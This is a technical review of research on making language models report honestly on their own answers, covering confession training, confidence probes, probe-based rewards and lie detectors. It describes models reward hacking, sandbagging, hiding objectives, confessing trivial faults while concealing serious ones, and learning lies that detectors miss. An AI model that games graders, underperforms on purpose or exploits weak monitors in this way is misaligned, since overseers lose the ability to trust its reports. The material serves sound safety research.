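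Barak and colleagues see an advantage in using the same weights for the answer and the confession. The model can draw on the internal activations from its answer when it confesses, including any reasoning it never wrote down. A monitor that reads only the text can't access them. Barak and colleagues haven't yet measured how much this helps. One way would be to compare a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers.

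### Why honesty could be the easiest way to earn the reward

The judge makes mistakes, so a model could in principle learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth will usually earn more reward. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so trying to trick the grader earns more answer reward on average.

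A judge can check a confession more easily than a denial. A model that rigged the tests can show how it did so, and the judge only has to check that claim, whereas checking a denial means searching the whole answer for problems. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, an honest admission earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

Let h be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, an admission has an expected reward of h and a denial d, so honesty pays when

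h > d.

The answer's reward doesn't appear in this comparison because the model keeps it in either case. A model that cheated can collect the reward for cheating and then the reward for admitting it.

The inequality is easiest to satisfy when the misbehaviour is blatant, because the model can then give clear evidence. It describes only the incentive, and training can reinforce an admission only if the model sometimes produces one, just as it can reinforce low confidence values only if the model sometimes reports them.

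### When concealment earns more

The inequality can fail when the misbehaviour is subtle. A reader commenting on the post by Barak and colleagues imagines a model that has tampered with a measurement in a complicated way. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering on its own. If the model explains what it did, there is a 5% chance that the judge will fail to understand and mark the explanation as inaccurate. Hiding the tampering therefore succeeds 99.9% of the time and explaining it succeeds 95% of the time, so the model does best to confess a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one.

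Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the model they judge, and a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. The two measures work best together. If the judge detects 0.1% of omissions and the penalty for each detected omission is P, concealment earns an expected reward of 0.999 − 0.001P, which falls below 0.95 only if P is more than 49 times the ordinary reward. If the judge detects 1%, P only has to be more than 4 times the ordinary reward.

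The commenter suggested a bonus that depends on the worst fault the model accurately confesses. For tampering that the judge understands only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward. With a bonus that large, the model would also gain by inventing a serious fault whenever the judge had more than a 20% chance of believing it.

Invented faults are a realistic concern. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) examines models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, along with a control model that had none. When questioned directly, the control model confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals that nobody had given it. The question largely determined the details. This reply did not result from a confession reward, but a judge without an answer key could easily believe one like it.

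A model also gains reward by concealing a fault if it can reliably predict what the judge will believe, which is most likely on tasks where the judge can't know the truth. Barak and colleagues answer that a model will rarely be certain of its prediction, and that admitting the fault is safer when it is uncertain.

All these cases could occur in the same model. It could learn to admit faults that are easy to demonstrate and conceal those that are hard to notice. Tests built around obvious misbehaviour would then make its confessions look more honest than they are.

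### Results on tests that induce misbehaviour

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, using relatively little data and computing power. The researchers tested it on tasks unlike those in training, designed to provoke scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), reward hacking, failures to follow instructions and hallucinations. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

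As OpenAI words it, that 4.4% figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. The share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed therefore depends on how often the model misbehaves. It would be about 7% (4.4/60) if the model misbehaved in 60% of cases, but 22% if it misbehaved in only 20%. Anyone relying on confessions needs to know this share for each type of misbehaviour, because an average can hide poor results on one test.

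In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. For each test, they gave another model a definition of the bad behaviour and had it place every confession in one of five categories. The confession could:

- name an objective that the model had failed because of the bad behaviour
- mention the behaviour elsewhere, for example among the uncertainties
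- say that the model was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred
- not mention it
- deny it

The extra training mainly turned hesitant reports into definite ones. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to report a failed objective and less likely to say that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model already tended to deny misbehaving or not mention it.

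One test of sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose, showed an apparent regression. The prompt told the model that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model was less likely to report a failed objective. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the misses were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

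A commenter found this worrying because the trained model did worse than the untrained one at exposing a motive. The result depends partly on whether the definition of sandbagging includes the motive. Barak and colleagues agreed that the result deserved more study and said confessions are currently better at eliciting what a model did than why. They suggested that establishing a motive generally requires an experiment, such as running the same prompt without the threshold and comparing the scores.

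Confessions also fail when the model hasn't detected its mistake. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or undetected errors, not from attempts to mislead. This is reassuring about honesty but less so about uncertainty, because users most need to know about errors the model makes confidently. A model that is confident in the wrong year for the Suez Canal won't confess the error. Confession training alone can't supply knowledge the model lacks, but training against outcomes can at least teach it how often it is wrong on similar questions.

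The fixed format also limits what the report can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model may honestly answer everything the report asks and still omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its chain of thought might reveal such a problem. They tested monitors on detecting properties of a model's behaviour, such as the influence of a hint. A monitor with the confession often did worse than one with the chain of thought, though the confession sometimes improved detection. They point out that many of these tests measured influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing, so they weren't a good match for confessions. Unlike reading the chain of thought, the method still worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning.

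### Training against a weak judge

In the most direct test of the incentive argument, Barak and colleagues deliberately used a weak judge. They trained a model on writing tasks that required a specified number of words in each sentence, like the letter above. The judge, which was bad at counting, scored both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit this by adding false word counts to its sentences.

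As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting answers with the wrong number of words, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures. The confessions were also highly accurate when the answer met the requirement, so the model had not simply learned to confess every time. The confessions probably improved because a judge that can't reliably count the words in a whole letter can still check a single sentence once the confession points to it.

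This result supports the claim that an imperfect judge can be good enough, but the task is favourable because anyone can verify a wrong word count and the model has little difficulty explaining it. The researchers also didn't repeat the run with the same answer reward but without confession training. They expected that confessions would not have improved in such a run, while a sceptic expected that they might have, because a model that learns a trick may become better at recognising it. Without that comparison, we can't attribute the whole rise to the confession reward.

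One person has published a small replication with Qwen3-8B. It used a similar task, writing five sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and gave separate GRPO rewards for the answer and the confession. A smaller model judged the answers. Because a word-counting program scored the confessions, the replication doesn't test whether confession training works without an answer key.

The model never began adding false counts on its own, so the prompt had to ask for a count after each sentence. The model then wrote the required number regardless of the true count in 95% of its responses before training and 81% after 100 steps. Only 5% to 10% of responses met the requirement at the start and end of training. The confessions became more honest over the same period. These figures are rough because they come from 64 responses at each stage.

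The replication also tested whether confessions stayed honest under pressure. Confessions still improved with training when the prompt said that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failures would count against the model. But when the prompt told the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, the share of failures it confessed fell to about 3%.

In another experiment, most false reports disappeared when models without confession training had to number every word before writing their reports. The models had made errors mainly because they didn't check, which matches OpenAI's finding about confusion. A developer may therefore get more accurate reports by requiring a check than by strengthening the reward for honesty.

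### Whether the training makes a model more honest

Training improved GPT-5 Thinking's confessions, but it may not have made the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before the training, and when the OpenAI researchers reviewed its failed confessions from that stage, they found no deliberate omissions. If the model wasn't hiding anything, the training had no dishonesty to correct, and the improvement may have come from more thorough reports.

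Some of it could also come from longer reports. The training judge tended to score longer confessions higher, and a longer report has more chances to mention a particular fault. False reports of misbehaviour did rise slightly on some tests. But the tests covered mostly unfamiliar tasks and used a different judge prompt, which asked about one specific behaviour, so the model can't simply have learned the quirks of the training judge. The researchers accept that they didn't design their tests to provoke dishonest confessions. They also argue that trying harder to find the truth is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

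Other experiments used models that did lie. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The researchers then gave the models a hidden objective and pressed them not to reveal it. Questioning the trained models detected the objective with an F1 score of 0.98, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and 1 is the best value. The original model lied throughout and scored 0. According to an unpublished follow-up, the effect almost vanished when the model was trained to make the admissions but not the mistakes. The model had already been honest in that setting, so training on the admissions alone taught it nothing new.

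In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a special honest output works better than general honesty training. They used five settings in which Claude models lied. In one, Claude gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm. In another, they had trained a model to follow an encrypted instruction and deny that the instruction existed.

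Without any intervention, the models gave honest responses 27% of the time on average. Training them on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52%, although the training data had nothing to do with the five settings. Also prompting them to be honest raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated data, such as code or web text, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement didn't come just from the models losing the ability to lie.

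Wang and colleagues then trained the model to be honest only inside marked passages, hoping it would treat them as a separate channel. This worked no better than the general training. They tried to sharpen the separation by giving the passages a distinctive style, and by training the model to lie outside them while telling the truth inside. Neither change helped. The model still sometimes lied in the honest passages, and training on those passages made its ordinary replies more honest too.

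These results come close to directly measuring spillover between an honest report and an ordinary answer, and they show it in both directions. They don't refute OpenAI's method, because Wang and colleagues trained on written examples, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning on the model's own confessions. Three of the five models Wang and colleagues used had also been specifically trained to lie or hide an ability. But a separate format and a reward only for honesty don't guarantee that a model treats the report differently from its other text. To test whether they help, a developer could start with a model that gives dishonest confessions and compare OpenAI's format with an ordinary follow-up question.

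Simply asking a model whether its own statements are true works quite well. When Wang and colleagues did this, the average AUROC was 0.82, even though they had trained some of the models to lie. Their best method, which combined honesty training with a special prompt, raised it to 0.88. Quoting the exchange back to the model worked better than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, which is how confessions are obtained. A developer should therefore check whether confession training beats these simpler alternatives.

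### Using confessions in training and deployment

The incentive argument assumes that a confession does not affect the answer's reward. A developer who learns from a confession that an answer is bad will be tempted to lower that reward, which breaks the assumption. Suppose the judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, and an admission lowers the answer's reward by an average of L. If the answer and the confession are both trained on their combined reward, an admission adds 0.9 − L to the total on average and a denial adds 0.5. Admitting the problem therefore adds more only if L is below 0.4. If an admission cancelled an answer reward of 1, a denial would earn 0.6 more than an admission.

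Segmenting the rewards changes this problem but doesn't remove it. The developer could apply the penalty only to the answer tokens and continue to reward the confession for honesty. The confession tokens would then get no direct reward for denial, but the answer tokens would get more reward when the confession admits no mistakes. The model could earn that reward by answering better, or by making mistakes that it doesn't recognise or that a judge won't catch. Because the same weights produce the answer and the confession, it might also learn to confess less.

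Filtering has a similar effect without using a reward. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are bad and the model confesses to 15 of them. The developer discards those 15 and trains the model to imitate the other 85. The share of bad answers falls from 20% to about 6%, but the five that remain are all failures the model didn't confess. If the training data also include the model's reports, the model learns to imitate the five false denials too. The training may well improve the answers, but the rate of confessed failures afterwards will be a poor guide to how many failures remain.

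Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures this effect on confessions. Wang and colleagues raise the related idea of using an honest version of a model to grade the original during training. They note that the honest version's assessments would have to withstand the training pressure, and they didn't test whether this is practical.

Using confessions to repair the training tasks is safer. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues suggested treating confessions as bug reports about faulty graders, prompts and reference solutions. If many confessions describe the same trick, the developer can fix the grader for every later response. The fix applies whether or not a response confessed, so ordinary training doesn't give a response a higher reward for denying the trick. A model that understood the process and planned ahead could still have a reason not to confess.

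Barak and colleagues want to expand confession training to all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning, which is possible because the judge needs no answer key. In the discussion of their January 2026 post, they said confessions needed more study before deployment. One risk is that a user could fake a confession request. A commenter reported extracting restricted information from more than 20 models with a fake system message that asked for it in a field the user supposedly couldn't see. The researchers replied that a deployed model would have to accept confession requests only from a genuine system message, and that a confession needs to report that the model withheld something and why, without revealing what.

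## Estimating confidence with a separate model or from internal activations

With confessions and segmented rewards, the same weights still produce the answer and the report on it. A developer can separate the two completely by freezing the answering model's weights after training and then fitting a separate estimator of whether its answers are right. Fitting the estimator can't change any answer, so it can't lower accuracy or make the model evasive. The estimator also doesn't choose the answers it scores, so its training needs no correctness reward to prevent deliberate errors.

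The main drawback is that the estimator can become inaccurate when the questions or the model change, because it learns from one model's answers to one set of questions.

### Classifiers, assessors and probes

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with several estimators of this kind. They collected solutions from the model they had trained with plain RLVR, marked each one right or wrong, and trained a classifier to predict the mark from the question and the solution. One version of the classifier minimised the logarithmic score and another the Brier score, both proper scoring rules.

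The classifier started from Qwen2.5-7B, the same base model as the answering model. The developer therefore has to train two large models and run both for every answer. A linear probe needs much less compute. It takes the final-layer activations that the answering model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

Li and colleagues compared CoCA with other estimators that give a confidence before the model answers. Their assessor is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that sees only the question. It can help a developer decide where to send a question before any model tries to answer it, but it can't detect a mistake in a particular solution. Their probe is a small two-layer network that takes the answering model's activations as input.

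### Accuracy on familiar questions

On the subject they were trained on, the separate classifiers in Damani and colleagues' comparison did about as well as RLCR:

| Training data | Estimator | AUROC, same subject | ECE, same subject | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Classifier, log score | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Classifier, Brier score | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
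| HotpotQA | Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Classifier, log score | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Classifier, Brier score | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics | Linear probe | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The probe's ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA overstates its usefulness. The answering model was right 63% of the time, so giving 63% for every answer would yield an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23. The probe's Brier score was 0.24. It had learned roughly how often the model was right, but almost nothing about which answers were right. The classifiers scored 0.22, only slightly better than the constant estimate.

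On mathematics, the classifiers separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67). Li and colleagues found something similar with a 7-billion-parameter answering model. All the methods in this table trained only on mathematics:

| Estimator | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, code | ECE, code | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
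| Assessor | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Probe | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| CoCA | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

CoCA's lower AUROC on mathematics may be partly due to chance, because half of the mathematics average comes from the small AIME24 and AIME25 sets. With a 3-billion-parameter model, CoCA had the highest AUROC on mathematics (0.88, versus 0.83 for the assessor and 0.84 for the probe). On code, it had the highest AUROC at all three model sizes tested.

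Freezing the answering model preserved its accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, the frozen model got 50.2% of mathematics problems and 31.4% of factual questions right, compared with 47.9% and 28.9% for CoCA. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored more than 10 percentage points higher than CoCA on code (57.2% against 46.7%). A developer who can't accept any loss of accuracy therefore has a good reason to use a separate estimator.

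Ma and colleagues tested a small network that estimates confidence from statistics of a GRPO-trained model's token probabilities. On AIME24, its ECE was 0.363, almost the same as the 0.370 from the raw probability of the whole response, and its AUROC was worse, at 0.642 against 0.736. They conclude that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations so much that an estimator added afterwards can't correct the confidence.

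This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because the network didn't use the internal activations. The raw probability also separated right from wrong answers better than the network did, so useful information had survived training, but the network failed to use it.

### Why estimators do worse on new kinds of question

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, all the estimators had a higher ECE on unfamiliar datasets. For the model trained on HotpotQA, accuracy on the other datasets averaged 53.9%. An estimator that gave 53.9% for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25. The two classifiers did worse, scoring 0.27 and 0.32, as did the probe, which scored 0.38. A developer wouldn't know the average accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows that these estimates were of little use. RLCR did better, scoring 0.21, but after training on mathematics it also did worse than a constant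 estimate on unfamiliar datasets, with a Brier score of 0.28.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR might work better on new questions. The model writes out an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. It also has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, which may make what it learns more robust. And because the same model answers the question and estimates the confidence, its estimate can draw on the internal representations that produced the answer.

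An ablation in the RLCR paper suggests that the written analysis matters most. Without it, RLCR's ECE on the other datasets was slightly worse than the better classifier's (0.26 versus 0.24), and the two had nearly the same Brier score (0.26 and 0.27). If sharing weights were the main advantage, RLCR should have stayed ahead without the analysis. A separate model that also wrote an analysis might therefore match RLCR, although it would take more compute to run.

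The linear probe had access to the answering model's representations but generalised worst in the HotpotQA comparison, so that access alone does not ensure good generalisation. A more complex probe or one that reads a different layer might do better.

Li and colleagues argue that an estimator trained on fixed labels tends to learn superficial patterns, such as how difficult a problem looks. For instance, an estimator trained on mathematics might learn that answers to problems with many conditions are often wrong. This would help on other mathematics problems but could mislead it on code.

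Their probe's ECE of 0.71 on code is an extreme example. The model got 76.6% of code problems right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.23 of that error. If the probe's estimates were too low throughout, they averaged about 6% (0.766 − 0.71). Estimates of 6% on every answer would give a Brier score of 0.68, the same score they measured. The probe therefore seems to have predicted failure on almost every problem.

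A developer could correct an error like this by marking a modest number of code answers and raising all the estimates to match the observed success rate. This would fix the average but leave AUROC at 0.62, because AUROC doesn't change when the estimates stay in the same order.

The same problem affects lie detectors, which estimate whether a model is saying something it represents as false. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better than the trained detectors. A wrong answer isn't always a lie, so this is indirect evidence about confidence, but it suggests that a developer should compare a specially trained estimator with a larger model prompted to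 judge whether the answer is right.

### Refitting after the answering model changes

An estimator's confidence estimates apply to the version of the model whose answers it was fitted to. Suppose an assessor is perfectly calibrated for the base Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the model is right 39.7% of the time. RLVR then raises the model's accuracy to 63%. The assessor takes only the questions as input, and they haven't changed, so its estimates stay the same and are now about 23 percentage points too low on average.

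A classifier that reads the solutions can partly adjust as the model is trained, but training also changes the solutions. If hesitant wording used to accompany wrong answers and the trained model never produces it, that wording can no longer help the classifier detect errors. A probe has a similar problem, because further training can change how activations relate to errors.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published evidence that probes can fail on a retrained model. Its researchers tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes and a classifier based on token probabilities. When they prompted 31 open-weight models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the probes and the token-probability classifier did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to lie. Ordinary training is less likely to cause such a large change, but a detector that works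 on one version of a model may not work on the next.

To refit an estimator, the developer has to sample new answers from the updated model and mark them. Fitting a linear probe to these answers takes little compute, so most of the work is in generating and marking them. The developer should hold out some of the marked answers to test the refitted estimator.

### Using a probe as a reward

A developer could also use the estimator to train the answering model, by rewarding answers that the estimator rates as likely to be right. This would be most useful where no answer key exists, such as in long factual essays, because running a probe costs much less than having a person or a large model check every claim.

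Training a model to score well on a probe can favour answers the probe overrates. Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. The probe gives the first a 90% chance of being right, but the real chance is 60%. It gives the second 80%, which is accurate. A reward based on the probe favours the first answer, even though the second is more likely to be right. Training on that reward would raise the probe's average estimate while lowering accuracy.

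Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, argue that this approach can work anyway. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and check the claims in sample answers. They then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's judgements:

- a localisation probe, which finds the checkable claims in an answer
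- a classification probe, which estimates the chance that a claim is false
- a retraction probe, which scores attempts to withdraw a false claim
- a correction probe, which scores attempts to replace a false claim with a true one

During training, the classification probe flags a claim that is probably false. In a separate context, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a response. The retraction or correction probe then scores that response. The trainer multiplies this score by two others, for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma assigns in text, so a response that scores near zero on any of the three gets almost no reward.

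Prasad and colleagues calculated the reward by applying a probe to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which read the response after the trained model had written it. Changes in the trained model's activations therefore can't affect the reward unless they change the text. This removes the direct pressure on the model to develop activations that the probe scores highly, but training still rewards it for writing text that the probe overrates.

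### What the probe reward achieved

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but the reward caused only part of that reduction. The trained model alone made 10% fewer. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 points came from the repairs themselves. The system also generated 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one.

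Much of the benefit comes from using the probes when the model answers rather than from training against them. With the same monitoring and inserted repairs, the original model achieved about the same reduction as the trained system did without inserted repairs (31%). Training was still useful, because the model's repairs succeeded more often as training went on.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

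They checked for several side effects. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Results on most standard benchmarks barely changed, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

They also tested whether the reward probes still worked after training. They used the probes to choose among 32 repairs, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one. The chosen repairs were about equally successful in both cases. This is encouraging because the retraction and correction probes were the ones that training put direct pressure on. But the check covered only one training run and measured how well the probes ranked repairs, not whether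 their probabilities were still calibrated.

The classification probe, which the reward didn't directly target, had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. On the trained model's answers, with repairs inserted, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it flagged only 56% of all false claims. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many errors at the threshold a developer chooses. These figures can't be compared with an AUROC, so they don't show whether training made the probe worse.

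Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes can learn the same mistake and the evaluation won't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that their protection may fail with more training. The run lasted 360 steps, so it shows only that a probe can withstand moderate training pressure.

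### Training with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe less directly, as a lie detector that influences only the labels on the training data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. They trained the probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

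The labels simulate a cheap labeller who prefers lies that go unnoticed, and an expensive one who reviews anything the detector flags. An undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The labelling rule turns these values into preferences, so that an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12%. (The 2025 paper prints 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%.)

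Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model can't predict which ones. A lie is then worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average, which is less than the value of the truth if t is above one third. Even a mediocre detector should therefore make honesty the better policy. If the model can learn which lies will go undetected, however, those lies are worth 2 and honesty is worth only 1, however small their share.

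The results depended heavily on the training algorithm. Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies without sampling new ones. These three models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, show the range of outcomes:

| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
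| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose sharply to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. That detection rate is far above the one-third threshold, so the GRPO models weren't lying at random. With DPO, deception rose only gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. GRPO scores many of the model's own replies, which gives the model more chances to discover what earns a high reward.

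The strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model also mattered. This penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought GRPO's deception rate close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of replies were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

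Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms such as DPO that don't explore, and a strong KL penalty towards a trusted model. They also recommend a separate monitor that isn't used in the labelling. The first three measures reduce the chance of training a deceptive model, but the developer still needs the monitor to find out whether they worked.

### Whether larger models are safer to train this way

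A larger model might be easier to monitor, because lies and truth are easier to tell apart in its activations. But it might also learn more quickly which lies go undetected. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the effect of size with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

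When the detector caught 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest Llama model's replies were undetected lies, compared with 14% of the largest model's. This decrease with model size was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers could run few experiments with the largest model.

The improvement came from the larger reference models being less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and from the KL penalty keeping the trained models close to them. It didn't come from weaker incentives to deceive, since with less accurate detectors, larger reward models became better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. A developer who starts from a less honest model shouldn't expect the same result.

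Like the confidence estimators, the detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on replies written by other models and applied it to replies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama itself. At its most sensitive settings, the detector wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful replies. When set to catch 90% of lies, detectors trained on Qwen models' activations from a different dataset wrongly flagged over 30% of the truthful replies in the main dataset.

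Neither of these studies put the detector directly into the reinforcement learning reward. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary, *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of training can teach a model to hide its deception, but that a strong enough KL or probe penalty prevents this.

These experiments are a harder test than most confidence training because the simulated labellers are designed to prefer undetected lies. A developer who has an answer key can reward correct answers directly, so the model gains nothing from a wrong answer that a probe rates highly. If there is no answer key, the model can learn to exploit the probe's errors, and the lie-detector results show that whether it does so can depend on details such as the algorithm and the size of the KL penalty.

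### Using the estimate only to reduce noise

A developer can also use the estimate during training without rewarding the model for it. An unreviewed student report from a Stanford course proposes using the estimate only to reduce noise in the gradient. The mathematics behind the proposal is standard, so it doesn't depend on the report's reliability.

Policy-gradient training multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's reward. This gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy, because the reward depends on which responses the model happens to sample. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward. A right answer then affects training much more when the question is hard than when it is easy.

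Suppose the model samples G responses to a question x independently. Let R(yᵢ) be the reward for response yᵢ, and let c(yⱼ) be the probe's estimate that response yⱼ is right. The baseline for response i is the average estimate for all the other responses:

bᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ c(yⱼ), summed over all j except i.

The expected update from response i is

E[(R(yᵢ) − bᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ | x)] = ∇E[R] − E[bᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x)].

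The first term on the right is the gradient of the expected reward, which is what training should follow. The baseline would change the objective only if the second term weren't zero. Because bᵢ depends only on the other responses, it is independent of yᵢ, and the second term becomes

E[bᵢ] · Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = E[bᵢ] · ∇Σ π(y | x) = E[bᵢ] · ∇1 = 0.

The sums cover all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their total is zero. The baseline therefore does not change the objective, however wrong the probe is.

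The result no longer holds if the baseline includes the response's own estimate. If the trainer subtracts c(yᵢ) from R(yᵢ), the expected update becomes ∇E[R] − ∇E[c], with the probe held fixed. Training then rewards responses that the probe rates as likely to be wrong. Averaging the estimates over the whole group, including response i, causes the same error, but with eight responses the unwanted term has a weight of only one eighth.

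A poor probe can still make training noisier. The average squared value of R − b is a rough measure of this noise. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time:

| Baseline | Average of (R − b)² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Reward of one other response | 0.38 |
| Average reward of seven other responses | 0.21 |
| Probe estimates averaging 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Probe estimates averaging 0.3 | 0.39 |

The figures for the probe assume that its average estimate hardly varies between groups. A good probe halves the noise with two responses per question but helps little with eight, because the rewards for the other responses already provide a good baseline. The method is therefore most useful when sampling responses takes a lot of compute. A probe that has become inaccurate during training slows learning but doesn't push the model towards worse answers.

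The proof covers only the subtraction, and not GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that standard deviation depends on the response's own reward. The proof also requires the trainer to treat the baseline as fixed when updating the model's weights. The probe can't have been fitted to the response being scored, because its estimates for the other responses would then depend on that response.

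When these conditions are met, the model has no direct incentive to change the probe's readings. Training on answers can still change the activations as a side effect, so the probe needs refitting. The method also can't replace a missing answer key, because R has to come from somewhere else. For open-ended tasks like those of Prasad and colleagues, the developer still has to obtain reliable judgements or accept the risk of using the probe as a reward.

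## When the truth cannot be checked or depends on the report

The rewards described so far compare a reported confidence with a label that marks the answer right or wrong. These labels come from an answer key, a program, a person or another model, all of which are sometimes wrong, so even a proper scoring rule teaches the model to predict the label rather than the truth. The report can also change the outcome, as when a public forecast of a bank run makes people withdraw their money, and then several different reports may be accurate, or none.

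### Predicting the grader

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to its answer being right but only a 40% probability to the grader accepting it. This could happen if the answer key repeats a common error. Under a Brier penalty, the model does best to report 40%, which has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.49 for an honest report of 90%. If the developer measures calibration with the same grader, the 40% reports will look perfectly calibrated, because the grader accepts 40% of such answers.

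Grader error can also distort which answer the model gives. Under RLCR, which adds a reward for correctness, the expected reward for the best report is the square of the chance that the grader accepts the answer. The answer above has an expected reward of 0.16. A popular misconception that the grader accepts 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.36, even if the model gives it only a 10% chance of being true. RLCR still favours the answer most likely to be marked right, which in this case is the misconception.

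Random errors do less damage. If the grader gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whatever the answer, it accepts an answer with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The best report is 0.82 when p is 0.9, and 0.18 when p is 0.1. The reports move towards 0.5 but keep their order, and the answer most likely to be right is still the one most likely to be accepted. A developer who knows the error rate can recover p from the report by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8. This correction doesn't work if the errors depend on the question in a way that the model can predict but the developer can't.

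### Eliciting latent knowledge

Predictable errors are hardest to fix when nobody can check the truth. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The task is to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts its developers can't observe.

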